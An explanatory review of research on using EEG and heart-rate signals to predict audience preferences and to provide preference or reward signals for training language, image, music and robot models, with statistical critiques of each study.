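Using EEG instead of fMRI to forecast a population's choices would make each new item cheaper to test. But most of the fMRI forecasts rely on the nucleus accumbens, which EEG cannot isolate. EEG forecasts therefore have to use activity near the surface of the brain, and much of that activity comes from seeing, hearing and paying attention.

### What a scalp recording offers

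Scalp voltage fluctuates at many speeds at once, and software can separate it into frequency bands, such as theta (4–7 cycles per second), alpha (8–12), beta (15–30) and the faster gamma. A band's power is the strength of the signal within it. Alpha power tends to fall when the tissue underneath is active, so low alpha power at the back of the head suggests a viewer is processing a lot of what they see. Researchers also subtract the logarithm of alpha power over the left forehead from the same figure for the right. A high result means the left side is more active. Some researchers take this as a sign of pleasure, while others think it reflects only an urge to approach, which can also accompany anger.

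An evoked response is the change in voltage just after an event. The N400, for instance, is a dip about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its sentence. A single response is tiny compared with the background activity, so researchers usually average dozens of them. This is hard to do when rating a chatbot's answer, because people normally read each sentence once.

Band power and evoked responses describe how one person's brain reacts. Researchers can also measure whether several people's brains react in the same way at the same moment.

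### Similarity between viewers

For two people watching the same film, the basic calculation is an ordinary correlation. If x and y are their voltages at the same instants, then

r = cov(x, y) / (s_x · s_y)

where cov is the covariance and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the signals rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

The voltage at one electrode mixes many sources, most of which have nothing to do with the film. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, therefore combined 64 electrodes into a weighted sum, using the same weights w for every viewer. They chose the weights that maximised the inter-subject correlation (ISC):

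ISC(w) = wᵀR₁₂w / √(wᵀR₁₁w · wᵀR₂₂w)

R₁₂ holds the covariances between one viewer's electrodes and another's, pooled over every pair of viewers. R₁₁ and R₂₂ hold the covariances among each viewer's own electrodes. The numerator measures what the viewers share, and the denominator scales it by how much their signals vary overall. The researchers kept the three best sets of weights and added up their correlations to give each clip a score. Choosing weights this way will find some agreement even in noise. For the advertisements described below, however, they used the same weights for every clip and chose them without using anyone's ratings, so the procedure could not by itself make popular clips score higher.

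Twelve people wearing EEG caps watched 20 Super Bowl advertisements and rated each from 1 to 10. An online panel of more than 7,000 people had rated the same advertisements. The EEG similarity score correlated at 0.81 with the panel's ratings, but at only 0.51 with the 12 viewers' average ratings. The researchers' test of that difference gave p = 0.047, but it treats the two correlations as independent even though both use the same EEG scores. A test that allows for this overlap gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than the paper reports.

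In many of the fMRI studies, the people in the scanner and the public had answered different questions, which may have handicapped self-report. Here both groups rated the same advertisements, and self-report did well, with the small group's ratings correlating at 0.77 with the panel's. The three correlations are enough to work out how much of the variation in the panel's ratings the two predictors explain together:

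R² = (0.81² + 0.77² − 2 · 0.81 · 0.77 · 0.51) / (1 − 0.51²) ≈ 0.83

Self-report alone explains 0.59, and adding EEG raises this by about 0.24. That is a large gain over a baseline that already worked, and the best evidence in this literature that EEG can add to ratings. But it comes from 12 people and 20 advertisements, and the correlation fell from 0.90 for the first ten advertisements to 0.73 for the second ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second set is −0.06 to 0.95.

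Dmochowski and colleagues also recorded 16 people watching the first episode of *The Walking Dead*. The similarity of their EEG responses correlated at 0.40 with how often viewers had tweeted about each scene during the original broadcast, and at 0.60 with audience size each minute. The second correlation uses 86 minutes of data, but each similarity score covered the previous three minutes, so neighbouring scores overlap and far fewer than 86 observations are independent. Neither outcome measures liking, since people also tweet to complain.

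The signals that viewers shared mostly arose within two seconds of an event on screen. This suggests that the similarity between viewers' responses reflects how firmly a clip holds their attention. The researchers acknowledge that something else, such as production quality, might make a clip both popular and absorbing. If so, software that analysed the video could make the same forecast without EEG.

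Other results are mixed. When another 14 people watched the advertisements in an fMRI scanner, the similarity of their responses did not significantly predict the panel's ratings (r = 0.34). Bridwell, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical Response Similarities Predict which Audiovisual Clips Individuals Viewed*, could tell from similarity which clip a person had watched, but found no relation between similarity and how much people liked the clip. This only partly conflicts with the Super Bowl experiment, where similarity tracked the viewers' own ratings less well than the panel's. *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* links a population's preferences to a related measure, how closely one person's responses match when they watch the same video again.

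Similarity also depends on everyone seeing or hearing the same material at the same time, which suits generated video and speech. People read at their own pace, so to use the method on written answers, a developer would have to flash the words at a fixed speed or track readers' eyes and realign the recordings afterwards.

### Trailers and food advertisements

Boksem and Smidts (2015), in *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies*, tested whether EEG could improve on what people said about films. Participants watched trailers for 18 films, rating how much they liked each film and naming a price they would pay for the DVD, then ranked all 18. According to Live Science's *Blockbuster or Bust?*, the more beta activity a person showed during a trailer, the higher that person ranked the film. Gamma activity was related to the film's commercial success but not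 to viewers' individual preferences. Adding either measure improved on models that used only stated preferences.

As in the fMRI studies, different signals tracked individual and public choices. However, the viewers were Dutch and the box-office figures American, so stated preferences may have failed partly because the two audiences differed. The study also has only 18 outcomes, and EEG has so many combinations of frequency band and electrode that some would match those outcomes by chance, as would happen when searching a whole brain scan. In an account for Rotterdam School of Management, Boksem describes the testing as stringent and says a lucky result is very unlikely. A new set of films, with the band and electrodes chosen beforehand, would provide a better test.

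Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Machines learn neuromarketing*, gave a machine-learning model many EEG measures at once, including band power and similarity between viewers. Participants watched commercials for six food products, answered a questionnaire and then chose between the products. The model distinguished people's most and least preferred products with 68.5 per cent accuracy, about four percentage points better than the questionnaire alone. The researchers also reported better predictions of the commercials' success on YouTube, but that result is based on only six commercials.

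The gain in predicting choices is more useful to a developer because it concerns what a person does after giving a rating. Much other EEG research predicts the rating itself. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) looked for the EEG measures that most consistently reflect self-reported preference. *Neuromarketing Techniques to Enhance Consumer Preference Prediction* (2024) uses EEG and people's ratings of their emotions to predict how much they said they liked something. Research of this kind can't show that EEG adds information beyond the rating it predicts.

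### Six methods on the same advertisements

EEG is hard to compare with other methods across separate studies because each study uses different material. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) tested six methods on the same 37 television advertisements, with 277 participants in total. A different group took part in each session, and the eye-tracking group also provided the bodily measures.

The researchers had market data for 26 of the advertisements, which gave them each one's elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1 per cent change in advertising. An elasticity of 0.14 means that 10 per cent more advertising goes with 1.4 per cent more sales. They first predicted elasticity from the company and from self-report, which included liking, familiarity, recognition and the change in people's intention to buy. Then they added each of the other methods in turn.

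The table uses adjusted R², which falls when a new predictor explains too little to justify the extra complexity. The first row is calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Added to company and self-report | People analysed | Adjusted R² | p-value of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 0.54 | – |
| Implicit tests (reaction times to words and images) | 58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
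| Eye tracking | 29 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Heart rate, skin conductance and breathing | 29 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| EEG | 29 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| fMRI | 29 | 0.86 | 0.011 |

Only fMRI had significant incremental value, and only in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The researchers write that fMRI was also the only method to raise the adjusted R², but their figures include a small rise for the implicit tests that could easily be due to chance.

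When self-report was left out of the model, EEG predicted elasticity moderately well, as did eye tracking. Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that these methods probably capture much of what people had already said. This is discouraging for a developer who already has ratings, because the EEG signal was relevant but added nothing to self-report.

The researchers used only two EEG measures, alpha power at the back of the head and the difference between the two sides of the forehead, and averaged both over 30 seconds. The averaging put EEG at a disadvantage because it discarded timing information, which is EEG's main strength. The researchers suggest that analyzing shorter moments within an advertisement might have given better results. They did not test how similar the EEG responses were between viewers, a measure that had performed well on the Super Bowl advertisements.

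The fMRI result of 0.86 is also less secure than it looks. The model estimates 19 coefficients from 26 advertisements, leaving seven degrees of freedom. A model that flexible can fit its own data closely without predicting new advertisements. Correcting for the five methods tested raises the p-value to just over 0.05.

### Does the brain know what people cannot say?

Companies and journalists often describe successful forecasts from brain recordings as revealing knowledge that people are unaware they have. New Neuromarketing's article *Can Brain Waves Predict Box Office Movie Success?* tells cinemagoers that "your brain might already know which movie will be a hit before you do". The article is about a 2024 analysis by Boksem and colleagues of five sets of EEG recordings from people watching trailers.

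The best-known example involving AI outputs is *Are You for Real?* (Moshel and colleagues, 2022), which used photographs of real people and realistic faces generated by a neural network. One group said which faces were fake. Another group looked at the faces while wearing EEG caps, without knowing that some were artificial. According to the University of Sydney, where the researchers worked, a decoder identified the fakes from EEG 54 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people's answers.

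People's answers were only 37 per cent correct, while guessing would give about 50 per cent. Moshel and colleagues noted that participants tended to swap the labels, calling real faces fake and fake faces real. If the 37 per cent covers an even mix of real and fake faces, reversing every answer would give 63 per cent, which is better than the EEG. That would suggest people could see a difference between the two kinds of face but were wrong about what it meant, so their answers contained at least as much information as the recordings.

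The decoder also had an advantage over the people because it learned from correctly labeled examples. It could use any consistent difference in how the visual system responded, including a response to smoother skin or an odd background, without having any concept of a fake. An image classifier trained on the pixels could pick up those image features without EEG data.

Repetition can widen the gap further. Suppose that a measurement gives two overlapping bell curves, one for real faces and one for fakes, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If half the faces are fake, the best possible accuracy is

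Φ(d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 54 per cent corresponds to a d of 0.2. Averaging 16 independent recordings of the same face multiplies d by four, to 0.8, and raises the accuracy to about 66 per cent. The viewer has learned nothing in the meantime, but the test has become more sensitive. A person who gives one yes-or-no answer has no such opportunity, and may also set a high bar for calling a face fake.

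A fairer experiment would use the same people for both measures and let them see each face equally often. They would practise with feedback, then pick the fake from a pair and say how confident they were. If EEG still improved predictions of which face was fake after accounting for those answers, that would suggest the brain registered something the person couldn't report. Even then, a response in the visual system wouldn't show that the person believed the face was fake.

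A more sensitive test could be useful to a developer whether or not it revealed hidden knowledge. But there are cheaper ways to gain sensitivity than EEG, such as asking better questions or hiring more raters. And a developer wouldn't need EEG to identify generated faces, because the developer already knows which ones the model generated.

### How 24 songs became 10,000

The most widely reported forecast of this kind, *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023), used heart-rate sensors instead of EEG. The researchers played 33 people 24 recent songs, of which a streaming service had classified 13 as hits and 11 as flops. A commercial platform from Immersion Neuroscience, a company listed among the authors' affiliations, turned the heart data into a score called immersion. The company presents this score as a measure of attention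 and emotional response in the brain.

Listeners gave almost identical ratings to hits and flops they hadn't heard before, averaging 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. A simple statistical model with two measures derived from immersion correctly classified 69 per cent of hits and 62 per cent of flops. Because 24 songs are far too few for machine learning, the researchers then used software to generate 10,000 artificial observations that resembled the real ones. A model trained on half of these correctly classified 97.2 per cent of the other half.

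This procedure can produce near-perfect accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about hits. The ten thousand observations came from only 24 songs, an average of about 417 per song, so both halves contained many near-copies of the same few data points. The final model gave nearly all its weight to a nearest-neighbour method, which labels each example by finding the most similar ones in its training data. It could therefore score well just by matching near-copies.

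A critique on Princeton University's website calls this data leakage, meaning that information from the test data gets into the training data. The researchers should have set some songs aside before generating any artificial data. When the critics corrected the order and reran the analysis on the original data, accuracy was little better than random. They also found that, with the artificial dataset, a model could reach 100 per cent accuracy. They object that the paper uses "neural" or "brain" 70 times and "heart" or "cardiac" only five times, although the sensors measured the heart.

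The model also classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly, but this was not an independent check because the training data came from those same songs. A second analysis in the paper, using only the first minute of each song, better shows what the machine learning added. In that analysis, the model scored 74 per cent on artificial data and 66 per cent on the real songs, the same as the simple model.

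Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that they had no outside songs to test and that their model might have overfitted the data. In July 2023 Zak told PsyPost (*Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs*, 2023) that more songs and a different population should be tested, but that the high accuracy made him confident the results would replicate. Merritt and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the critique.

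EEG studies are prone to the same error, because they often have few items and hundreds of possible measures. Cutting each recording into short segments can cause it even without artificial data, if segments from one song or film end up in both the training and test sets. For a decoder meant to judge AI outputs, all recordings of a given output have to be in the same set. Otherwise the decoder can score well by recognising outputs from its training set.

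## What happened when brain signals were used to judge model outputs?

Few researchers have used EEG to judge the output of generative models, and their studies are small, with 10 to 49 participants each. They cover film reviews, answers to questions about pictures, generated images and generated music. In most of them, EEG contained some information about participants' verdicts. But software can often predict a verdict from the text or image itself, and only some of the researchers tested whether EEG improved on those predictions.

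### Film reviews scored with EEG

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a language model on preferences inferred from EEG. They used part of the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus (ZuCo), a public set of EEG and eye-tracking recordings. In that part, 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews (140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative) and were asked to identify the sentiment of each. People had written all the sentences, so the readers never saw a model's output.

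Preference training needs pairs of sentences, but the readers had seen one sentence at a time. Harada and Oseki therefore made pairs by rule, counting a positive sentence as preferred to any neutral or negative one. The sentiment labels came from an older dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Nobody asked the 12 readers which sentence they liked better. A reader might enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than a bland compliment, but the rule always counts the compliment as preferred.

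For each word, the decoder received a text embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word) and 840 EEG features recorded while the reader's eyes rested on that word. The decoder was Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single score. Training pushed the positive sentence's score above the other's, using the same kind of penalty used to train reward models.

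Unlike the hit-song researchers, Harada and Oseki kept their training and test sentences separate. They divided the sentences into ten groups and tested each group with a decoder trained on the other nine. Each group had 14 positive sentences and about 26 others, which makes 364 pairs per group and 3,640 in total. That total allows only one score per sentence, not one per reader, so differences between the readers' reactions must have been lost before the pairs reached the language model.

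The table shows the percentage of pairs the decoder put in the right order, for two versions of Llama. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| Text and EEG | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Text and random noise | 75.4 | 77.4 |

Adding EEG raised the decoder's accuracy by 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points over text alone. Both gains were statistically significant, which is evidence that EEG adds value beyond the text. If Harada and Oseki had compared EEG only with noise, the gains would have looked like 7.5 and 4.2 points, because adding noise made the decoder less accurate than it was with text alone.

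The gain over text may still be partly due to a weak text-only decoder. Modern software can easily tell a clearly positive sentence from a clearly negative one. Later in the same study, Harada and Oseki used a standard sentiment classifier, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on film reviews, to judge whether generated text was positive. If that classifier had ordered more than 82.9 per cent of the original pairs correctly, EEG could have added little.

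Eye movements may also have contributed. The reader's gaze determined which stretch of EEG was matched to each word, and eye movements themselves produce voltages at the scalp. Random noise contains no eye-movement signal, so the noise control can't separate the eyes' contribution from the brain's. A more informative control would have paired each sentence with the EEG recorded for a different sentence, which would keep the structure of real recordings and remove only their connection to the text.

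### Training a model on those scores

Harada and Oseki then used DPO to train GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They compared three sources of preference labels: the decoder with EEG, the text-only decoder (which they call AI feedback) and human sentiment ratings. The human ratings covered only 47 of the 400 sentences, enough for 506 pairs, so Harada and Oseki limited the other two sources to the same pairs.

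In testing, the trained models continued either the phrase "movie review:" or the first ten words of a neutral or negative sentence. GPT-4o judged which of two models had written the more positive continuation. The model trained with EEG did about as well as, or slightly better than, the models trained on human or AI feedback.

This comparison was very unlikely to show a difference. If the decoders were as accurate on these 506 pairs as on the full set, the text-only decoder would have labelled about 401 correctly and the one with EEG about 419, a net difference of 18 correct labels. The human labels should have been close to perfect, since the ratings also determined which sentences went into the pairs. If labels that are 83 per cent correct train a model as well as near-perfect ones, the test is probably not sensitive enough to detect a small improvement in labels.

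GPT-2-large's reviews became more positive as Harada and Oseki trained it on more pairs, even when the opening was negative. Given the start of a sentence asking whether anyone needs a 77-minute film to explain something, the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the characters. The pairs trained it to be positive, so these results don't show whether the 12 readers would have preferred its reviews. Harada and Oseki acknowledge that they tested only one task and that the method may not work for open-ended tasks or larger models.

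### Pairs of answers about images

In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, 21 participants judged pairs of model outputs, which is much closer to what AI developers ask of their raters. The pairs came from VLFeedback, an existing dataset with AI-generated preference annotations. The EEG was more closely related to human preference labels than to the AI annotations.

EEG matched the human labels better than the AI annotations, which suggests that it picked up something about how people judge. If it had tracked only obvious features of the answers, such as their length, it might have matched both about equally well. But it may have picked up only the decision itself. A person who has settled on the left-hand answer is in a different state from one who has settled on the right, and the label already records that choice.

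This EEG data consistently beat noise but did not improve on the reward models alone. Both can be true because every input a model has to learn to use makes the learning task harder.

### Why noise is easier to beat than nothing

Suppose a reward model predicts people's ratings with some remaining error, whose variance is σ². A researcher tries to correct that error with a linear regression on p extra inputs, fitted to n rated examples. If the inputs are pure noise, some of them will still line up with the error in those n examples by chance, and the regression will give them weight. On new examples, that weight only does harm. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected squared error on new examples rises to

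σ² · (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Now replace the noise with p EEG features that really do account for a share g of the remaining error. The expected squared error becomes

σ² · (1 − g) · (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

EEG therefore beats noise, on average, whenever g is above zero. To beat the reward model alone, it needs

g > p / (n − 1)

With 501 rated examples and 50 EEG features, adding EEG would improve predictions only if it accounted for more than 10 per cent of the reward model's remaining error. If it accounted for 5 per cent, the combined model's squared error would be about 6 per cent higher than the reward model's, compared with 11 per cent higher if noise replaced the EEG features. A researcher who compared EEG only with noise would therefore report a success even though adding EEG made the predictions worse.

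Researchers can reduce this loss of accuracy by using fewer features, recording more examples or penalising large weights. Neural networks don't follow the formula exactly, but in Harada and Oseki's experiment noise still lowered accuracy substantially, by 3.9 points with one version of Llama and 1.7 with the other. For *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, the result could mean that the EEG contained no useful information beyond what the reward models already had, or that it contained a little but 21 people did not provide enough data to extract it. More recordings would help only in the second case.

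Researchers still need the noise control to rule out gains that any extra input would bring, but beating noise shows only that a signal contains some relevant information. A developer deciding whether to buy headsets needs the comparison with a model that has no signal. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for a cheaper kind of implicit feedback. Adding mouse movements and webcam eye tracking to a text-based reward model raised its accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent.

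### Can EEG tell whether someone likes an image?

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to decide whether an image generator should try again. They intended the system for people who cannot easily speak or type, such as some people with the motor neurone disease ALS, but all ten participants were healthy.

GPT-4o wrote the requests for images, and the researchers chose 130 of them to cover 14 things that are difficult for image models, such as drawing the right number of objects. Participants read each request for five seconds, saw it with an image for three seconds, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated the same image again. The decoder used two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude the brain activity that moves the finger.

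The best decoder was LaBraM, a neural network already trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings. It identified the rating correctly in 80.7 per cent of trials, half of them satisfied and half unsatisfied. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, reached 77.9 per cent. Removing the electrodes over the front of the head lowered LaBraM's accuracy to 75.9 per cent. Removing those over the motor areas made the least difference, which supports the researchers' view that the decoder did not rely on preparation for the button press.

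The 80.7 per cent accuracy applies only to clear verdicts, because Zhang and colleagues discarded every trial on which the two ratings differed. They argue that ambiguous trials don't produce a distinct enough brain response. That may be right, but a system in use couldn't discard such trials, because it would have no second rating to identify them. If one trial in ten were ambiguous and the decoder performed at chance on those, its accuracy would fall to 77.6 per cent. Developers also most need help with doubtful cases, because the clear ones already have reliable labels.

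Zhang and colleagues don't say how they split the trials between training and testing. They report keeping 100 unique pairs of request and image, which suggests that the participants saw the same images. If so, a random split would put responses to the same image in both sets, which is a form of the data leakage found in the hit-song study. They write in their appendix that decoding remains limited without calibration to the individual, so the training data presumably also included other trials from the person being tested.

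The decoder could also be using timing as a shortcut. The researchers aligned each recording to the button press instead of to the appearance of the image. If people reject an image with an obvious fault faster than they accept a good one, the two-second window will start at a different point after the image appears for each verdict. The decoder could then detect how long the person took to answer. Testing a model that is given only the response time, which is easy to record, would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

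Zhang and colleagues also scored every image with VQA Score, which is the probability that a vision model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the request. Many of the requests included details that could be checked, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, so VQA Score could probably have predicted many of the satisfaction ratings. The researchers used it to evaluate the finished images but did not compare it with EEG as a predictor of satisfaction.

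### What made the images better?

In the second part of the study, a generator made an image and the system read the viewer's EEG. If the decoder put the probability that the viewer was satisfied at 50 per cent or higher, the system kept the image. Otherwise, a vision model such as GPT-4o compared the image with the original request, criticised it and rewrote the prompt, and the generator made a new image. The system allowed up to five rewrites.

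Five people then judged the images. With GPT-4o Image as the generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 64.8 per cent for the first attempt to 92.4 per cent at the end of the loop. The share also rose for the other six generators. All the published percentages fit a total of 210 judgements per condition, which would be 42 from each person.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the loop without EEG, in either the main experiments or the appendix, so the improvement has two possible explanations. EEG may have helped the system reject bad images and keep good ones, or the rewritten prompts may have produced better images. In the second case, the system could have rewritten every prompt without recording anyone.

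A calculation gives a sense of what rejection alone could do. Assume that rewriting achieves nothing, so every attempt has the same probability p of satisfying the viewer as the first one did. Assume also that the decoder is right with probability s = 0.807, whether or not the viewer is satisfied. It then accepts an image with probability

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The system makes up to five checks, and after five rejections it returns the sixth image without checking it. The final success rate is

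(ps / q) · [1 − (1 − q)⁵] + p · (1 − q)⁵

The last column of the table applies this formula to each generator. All figures are percentages.

| Image generator | First image | After the loop | Calculated for rejection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3 | 27.6 | 10 |
| Wanx-v1 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 19 |
| Wan2.2-t2i-flash | 33.3 | 65.2 | 65 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0 | 80.5 | 71 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8 | 92.4 | 88 |
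| Doubao-seedream-3-0 | 55.2 | 92.4 | 83 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1 | 95.2 | 85 |

For several generators, a decoder with the reported accuracy could account for most or all of the gain, so the loop's success is compatible with a useful EEG signal. For Stable Diffusion XL, it could account for only about a quarter, which suggests that the rewritten prompts produced much of the gain there. The calculation probably overstates the gain from rejection because it treats the attempts as independent, and a generator that miscounts the ice cubes once is likely to miscount them again.

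The results could have been the same even if the EEG contributed nothing, provided the rewritten prompts were good enough. One of Zhang and colleagues' two arguments against this is that quality rose steadily over the five rounds, which they take as evidence that EEG guided the process and did more than trigger random restarts. But the EEG supplied only a yes or a no, and all the advice about what to change came from the vision model, whose repeated criticism could produce the same steady rise.

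They also argue that the improvements "arise solely from the EEG-gated refinement process" because they never retrained the vision model. But a model can write a better prompt without being retrained. The appendix is somewhat confusing because it gives success rates of around 70 to 75 per cent for the strongest generators on the difficult requests. Those rates are higher than the generators' rates for first images and lower than their rates after the loop.

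Three further versions of the loop would settle whether the EEG is useful. One would rewrite every prompt five times, regardless of the viewer's response. Another would reject images at random, as often as the EEG did, the equivalent of a noise control. The third would use VQA Score to decide when to stop. If the EEG version beat only the random one, a developer would have no reason to record EEG, because software could make the decision equally well.

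Someone who can press a button doesn't need the EEG decoder. If the decision after each of the first five images is perfectly accurate, the formula gives a success rate above 99 per cent for GPT-4o Image. For a person who can't press a button or speak, EEG would provide a rating that the person has no other way to give. Accuracy of 80 per cent could then be valuable, though Zhang and colleagues would need to show that it holds for people with ALS.

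### Music rewarded for changing brain waves

Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, used EEG as the reward itself. They wanted MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, to produce music that relaxes people, and they took higher alpha power as a sign of relaxation. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 tracks through a consumer headband with one electrode. The reward for a track was the proportional change in alpha power from a silent baseline:

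r = (α_music − α_baseline) / α_baseline

No one's opinion of the music entered the reward.

The researchers cut each track into 20 to 25 seven-second clips and gave every clip the score of its whole session. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher score. On clips held back for validation, its average penalty fell from 0.80 to 0.56. A model that gave both clips in every pair equal odds would have a penalty of 0.69, so the trained model was only modestly better than guessing. It also overfit, which Neupane and colleagues attribute mainly to having just 43 distinct scores.

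Reinforcement learning against this reward model appeared to work extremely well, raising the predicted reward from about −3 to about 9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 12 corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99.99 per cent that a new clip would raise alpha power more than an old one.

The researchers then played people music from both the trained and the untrained MusicGen. Alpha power fell below the baseline with both models. It fell somewhat less with the trained one, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.381). The sample was small, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, as Neupane and colleagues say. Even so, the listeners' EEG showed nothing close to the reward model's near-certain predictions, and the rising reward alone would have made the training look successful.

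The baseline may have added to the problem. Participants kept their eyes closed during it, and closing the eyes raises alpha power by itself. If some of them opened their eyes when the music started, their alpha power would have dropped regardless of what was playing, and the reward would have wrongly penalized the music for that drop.

Other systems use EEG to steer generation without rating the result. *MindMelody* (2026) estimates a listener's emotional state from EEG, plans music to move that state towards a target and passes the plan to a music generator. A survey, *Foundation Models for Cross-Domain EEG Analysis Application* (2025), describes a system by Wijethunge and colleagues that comes closer to a rating. It uses EEG to find the passages of music that relax a listener, then uses MusicGen to generate personalised music to reduce stress. *MindPilot* (2026) keeps adjusting images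 until they evoke a chosen brain response. Such a system can evoke its exact target EEG pattern without making an image the viewer likes more.

### Errors that readers catch and errors they miss

EEG would help an AI developer most when the rater is wrong. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG in such cases in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, a study of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model. The researchers picked 60 picture descriptions that contained an error, all written by a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and took one false sentence and one true sentence from each.

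The 27 participants looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time, at 0.75 seconds per word. This is about three times slower than ordinary reading, but it lets researchers match each brain response to a single word. After each sentence, participants said whether it fitted the picture, and they were right 84.3 per cent of the time. Judging by their accuracy on each type of error, they missed about seven of the 60 false sentences on average.

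When participants caught an error, the false word evoked larger brain responses than a correct word at around 100 and 200 milliseconds. The N400, a response to ill-fitting words, also differed. The two early responses were smaller for errors that participants missed than for errors they caught. Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed errors did not set off the usual process of checking a fact.

The researchers also trained models to predict from EEG whether a word or sentence was false. This worked, but less well for errors that participants had missed than for those they had already marked as false. A developer would want a supplement to ratings to work best on the errors that raters miss. The result also counts against the hope that a reader's brain reliably registers mistakes that the reader overlooks.

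The recordings could still help developers decide which ratings to trust. The earliest difference between caught and missed errors appeared 50 to 120 milliseconds after the word, which is very soon for a reader to have understood it and compared it with a remembered picture. Zhu and colleagues interpret the larger response as a sign that the false word attracted attention. It is equally possible that people who were already paying attention responded more strongly to the word and then caught the error. In that case, a weak response would indicate a lapse in attention, and a developer could trust that person's label less.

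## Can brain responses to mistakes train agents?

Researchers who train robots with brain signals have mostly used reward and error signals, typically from people watching a robot, according to the review *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*. The main signal is the error-related potential, a brief EEG response that occurs after a person notices an error, whether their own or a machine's. A robot arm hitting a bottle is much easier to judge than a false sentence, which a reader has to understand before noticing the error. Anyone watching the arm can see the mistake, and a computer can log when it happened.

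### From a brain response to a reward

When someone sees a machine go wrong, the voltage over the middle of the scalp typically dips about a quarter of a second later, rises at about a third of a second and dips again within half a second. The times vary with the task. The response is only a few millionths of a volt, and a decoder has to pick it out from a single noisy recording.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Suzie Kim's master's thesis at Korea University, describes a typical decoder. Each recording covers two seconds from 32 electrodes at 256 readings a second, which makes 16,384 numbers. EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, turns them into a probability p that the person saw an error. It learns from labelled examples. The experimenters know when the robot made a mistake, so they can label the recordings that should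 contain the response without asking the participants. They couldn't label satisfaction with a chatbot's answer this way.

The thesis uses 1 − p as the neural part of the reward and combines it with rewards from the task itself. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, subtract p from 0.5 instead, so that a decoder with no idea either way contributes nothing:

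r_total = r_env + α · (0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the task reward, which depends only on success and collisions, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. The table shows an invented episode with α at 0.3 and a reward of 1 for success. The decoder raises a false alarm at the third step.

| What the arm does | p | Neural reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards a can | 0.2 | +0.09 | 0 |
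| Swings too close to a cereal box | 0.9 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Moves away from the box | 0.8 (false alarm) | −0.09 | 0 |
| Grasps the can | 0.3 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Puts the can on the target | 0.1 | +0.12 | 1 |

The episode's total reward is 1.06. It would have been 1.24 if the decoder had given 0.2 at the third step. The difference is small, but it lowers the reward for the move that corrected the earlier mistake, so training reinforces backing away from the box slightly less.

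Over many episodes, random false alarms mostly slow learning down. Suppose that the decoder outputs only 0.2 or 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time. A good move then earns an average of 0.18α, compared with 0.3α if the decoder were always right, and a bad move loses the same amount, so the average reward still favours good moves. False alarms do more harm if they follow a pattern. A decoder that reacted to any sudden movement would teach the arm to move slowly, whether or not anyone minded the speed.

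### An arm that none of the participants saw

In the thesis, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot. The software replayed their recordings as the simulated arm learned, so no one gave live feedback. The decoder was 70 to 90 per cent accurate for most participants.

Kim compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions, the hand-designed reward added points for staying close to an optimal path, and the neural reward added the EEG signal to the sparse reward. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the neural reward, 54 per cent with the hand-designed one and none with the sparse one. Kim calls the neural and hand-designed results comparable, although the arm succeeded about 28 per cent less often with the neural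 reward.

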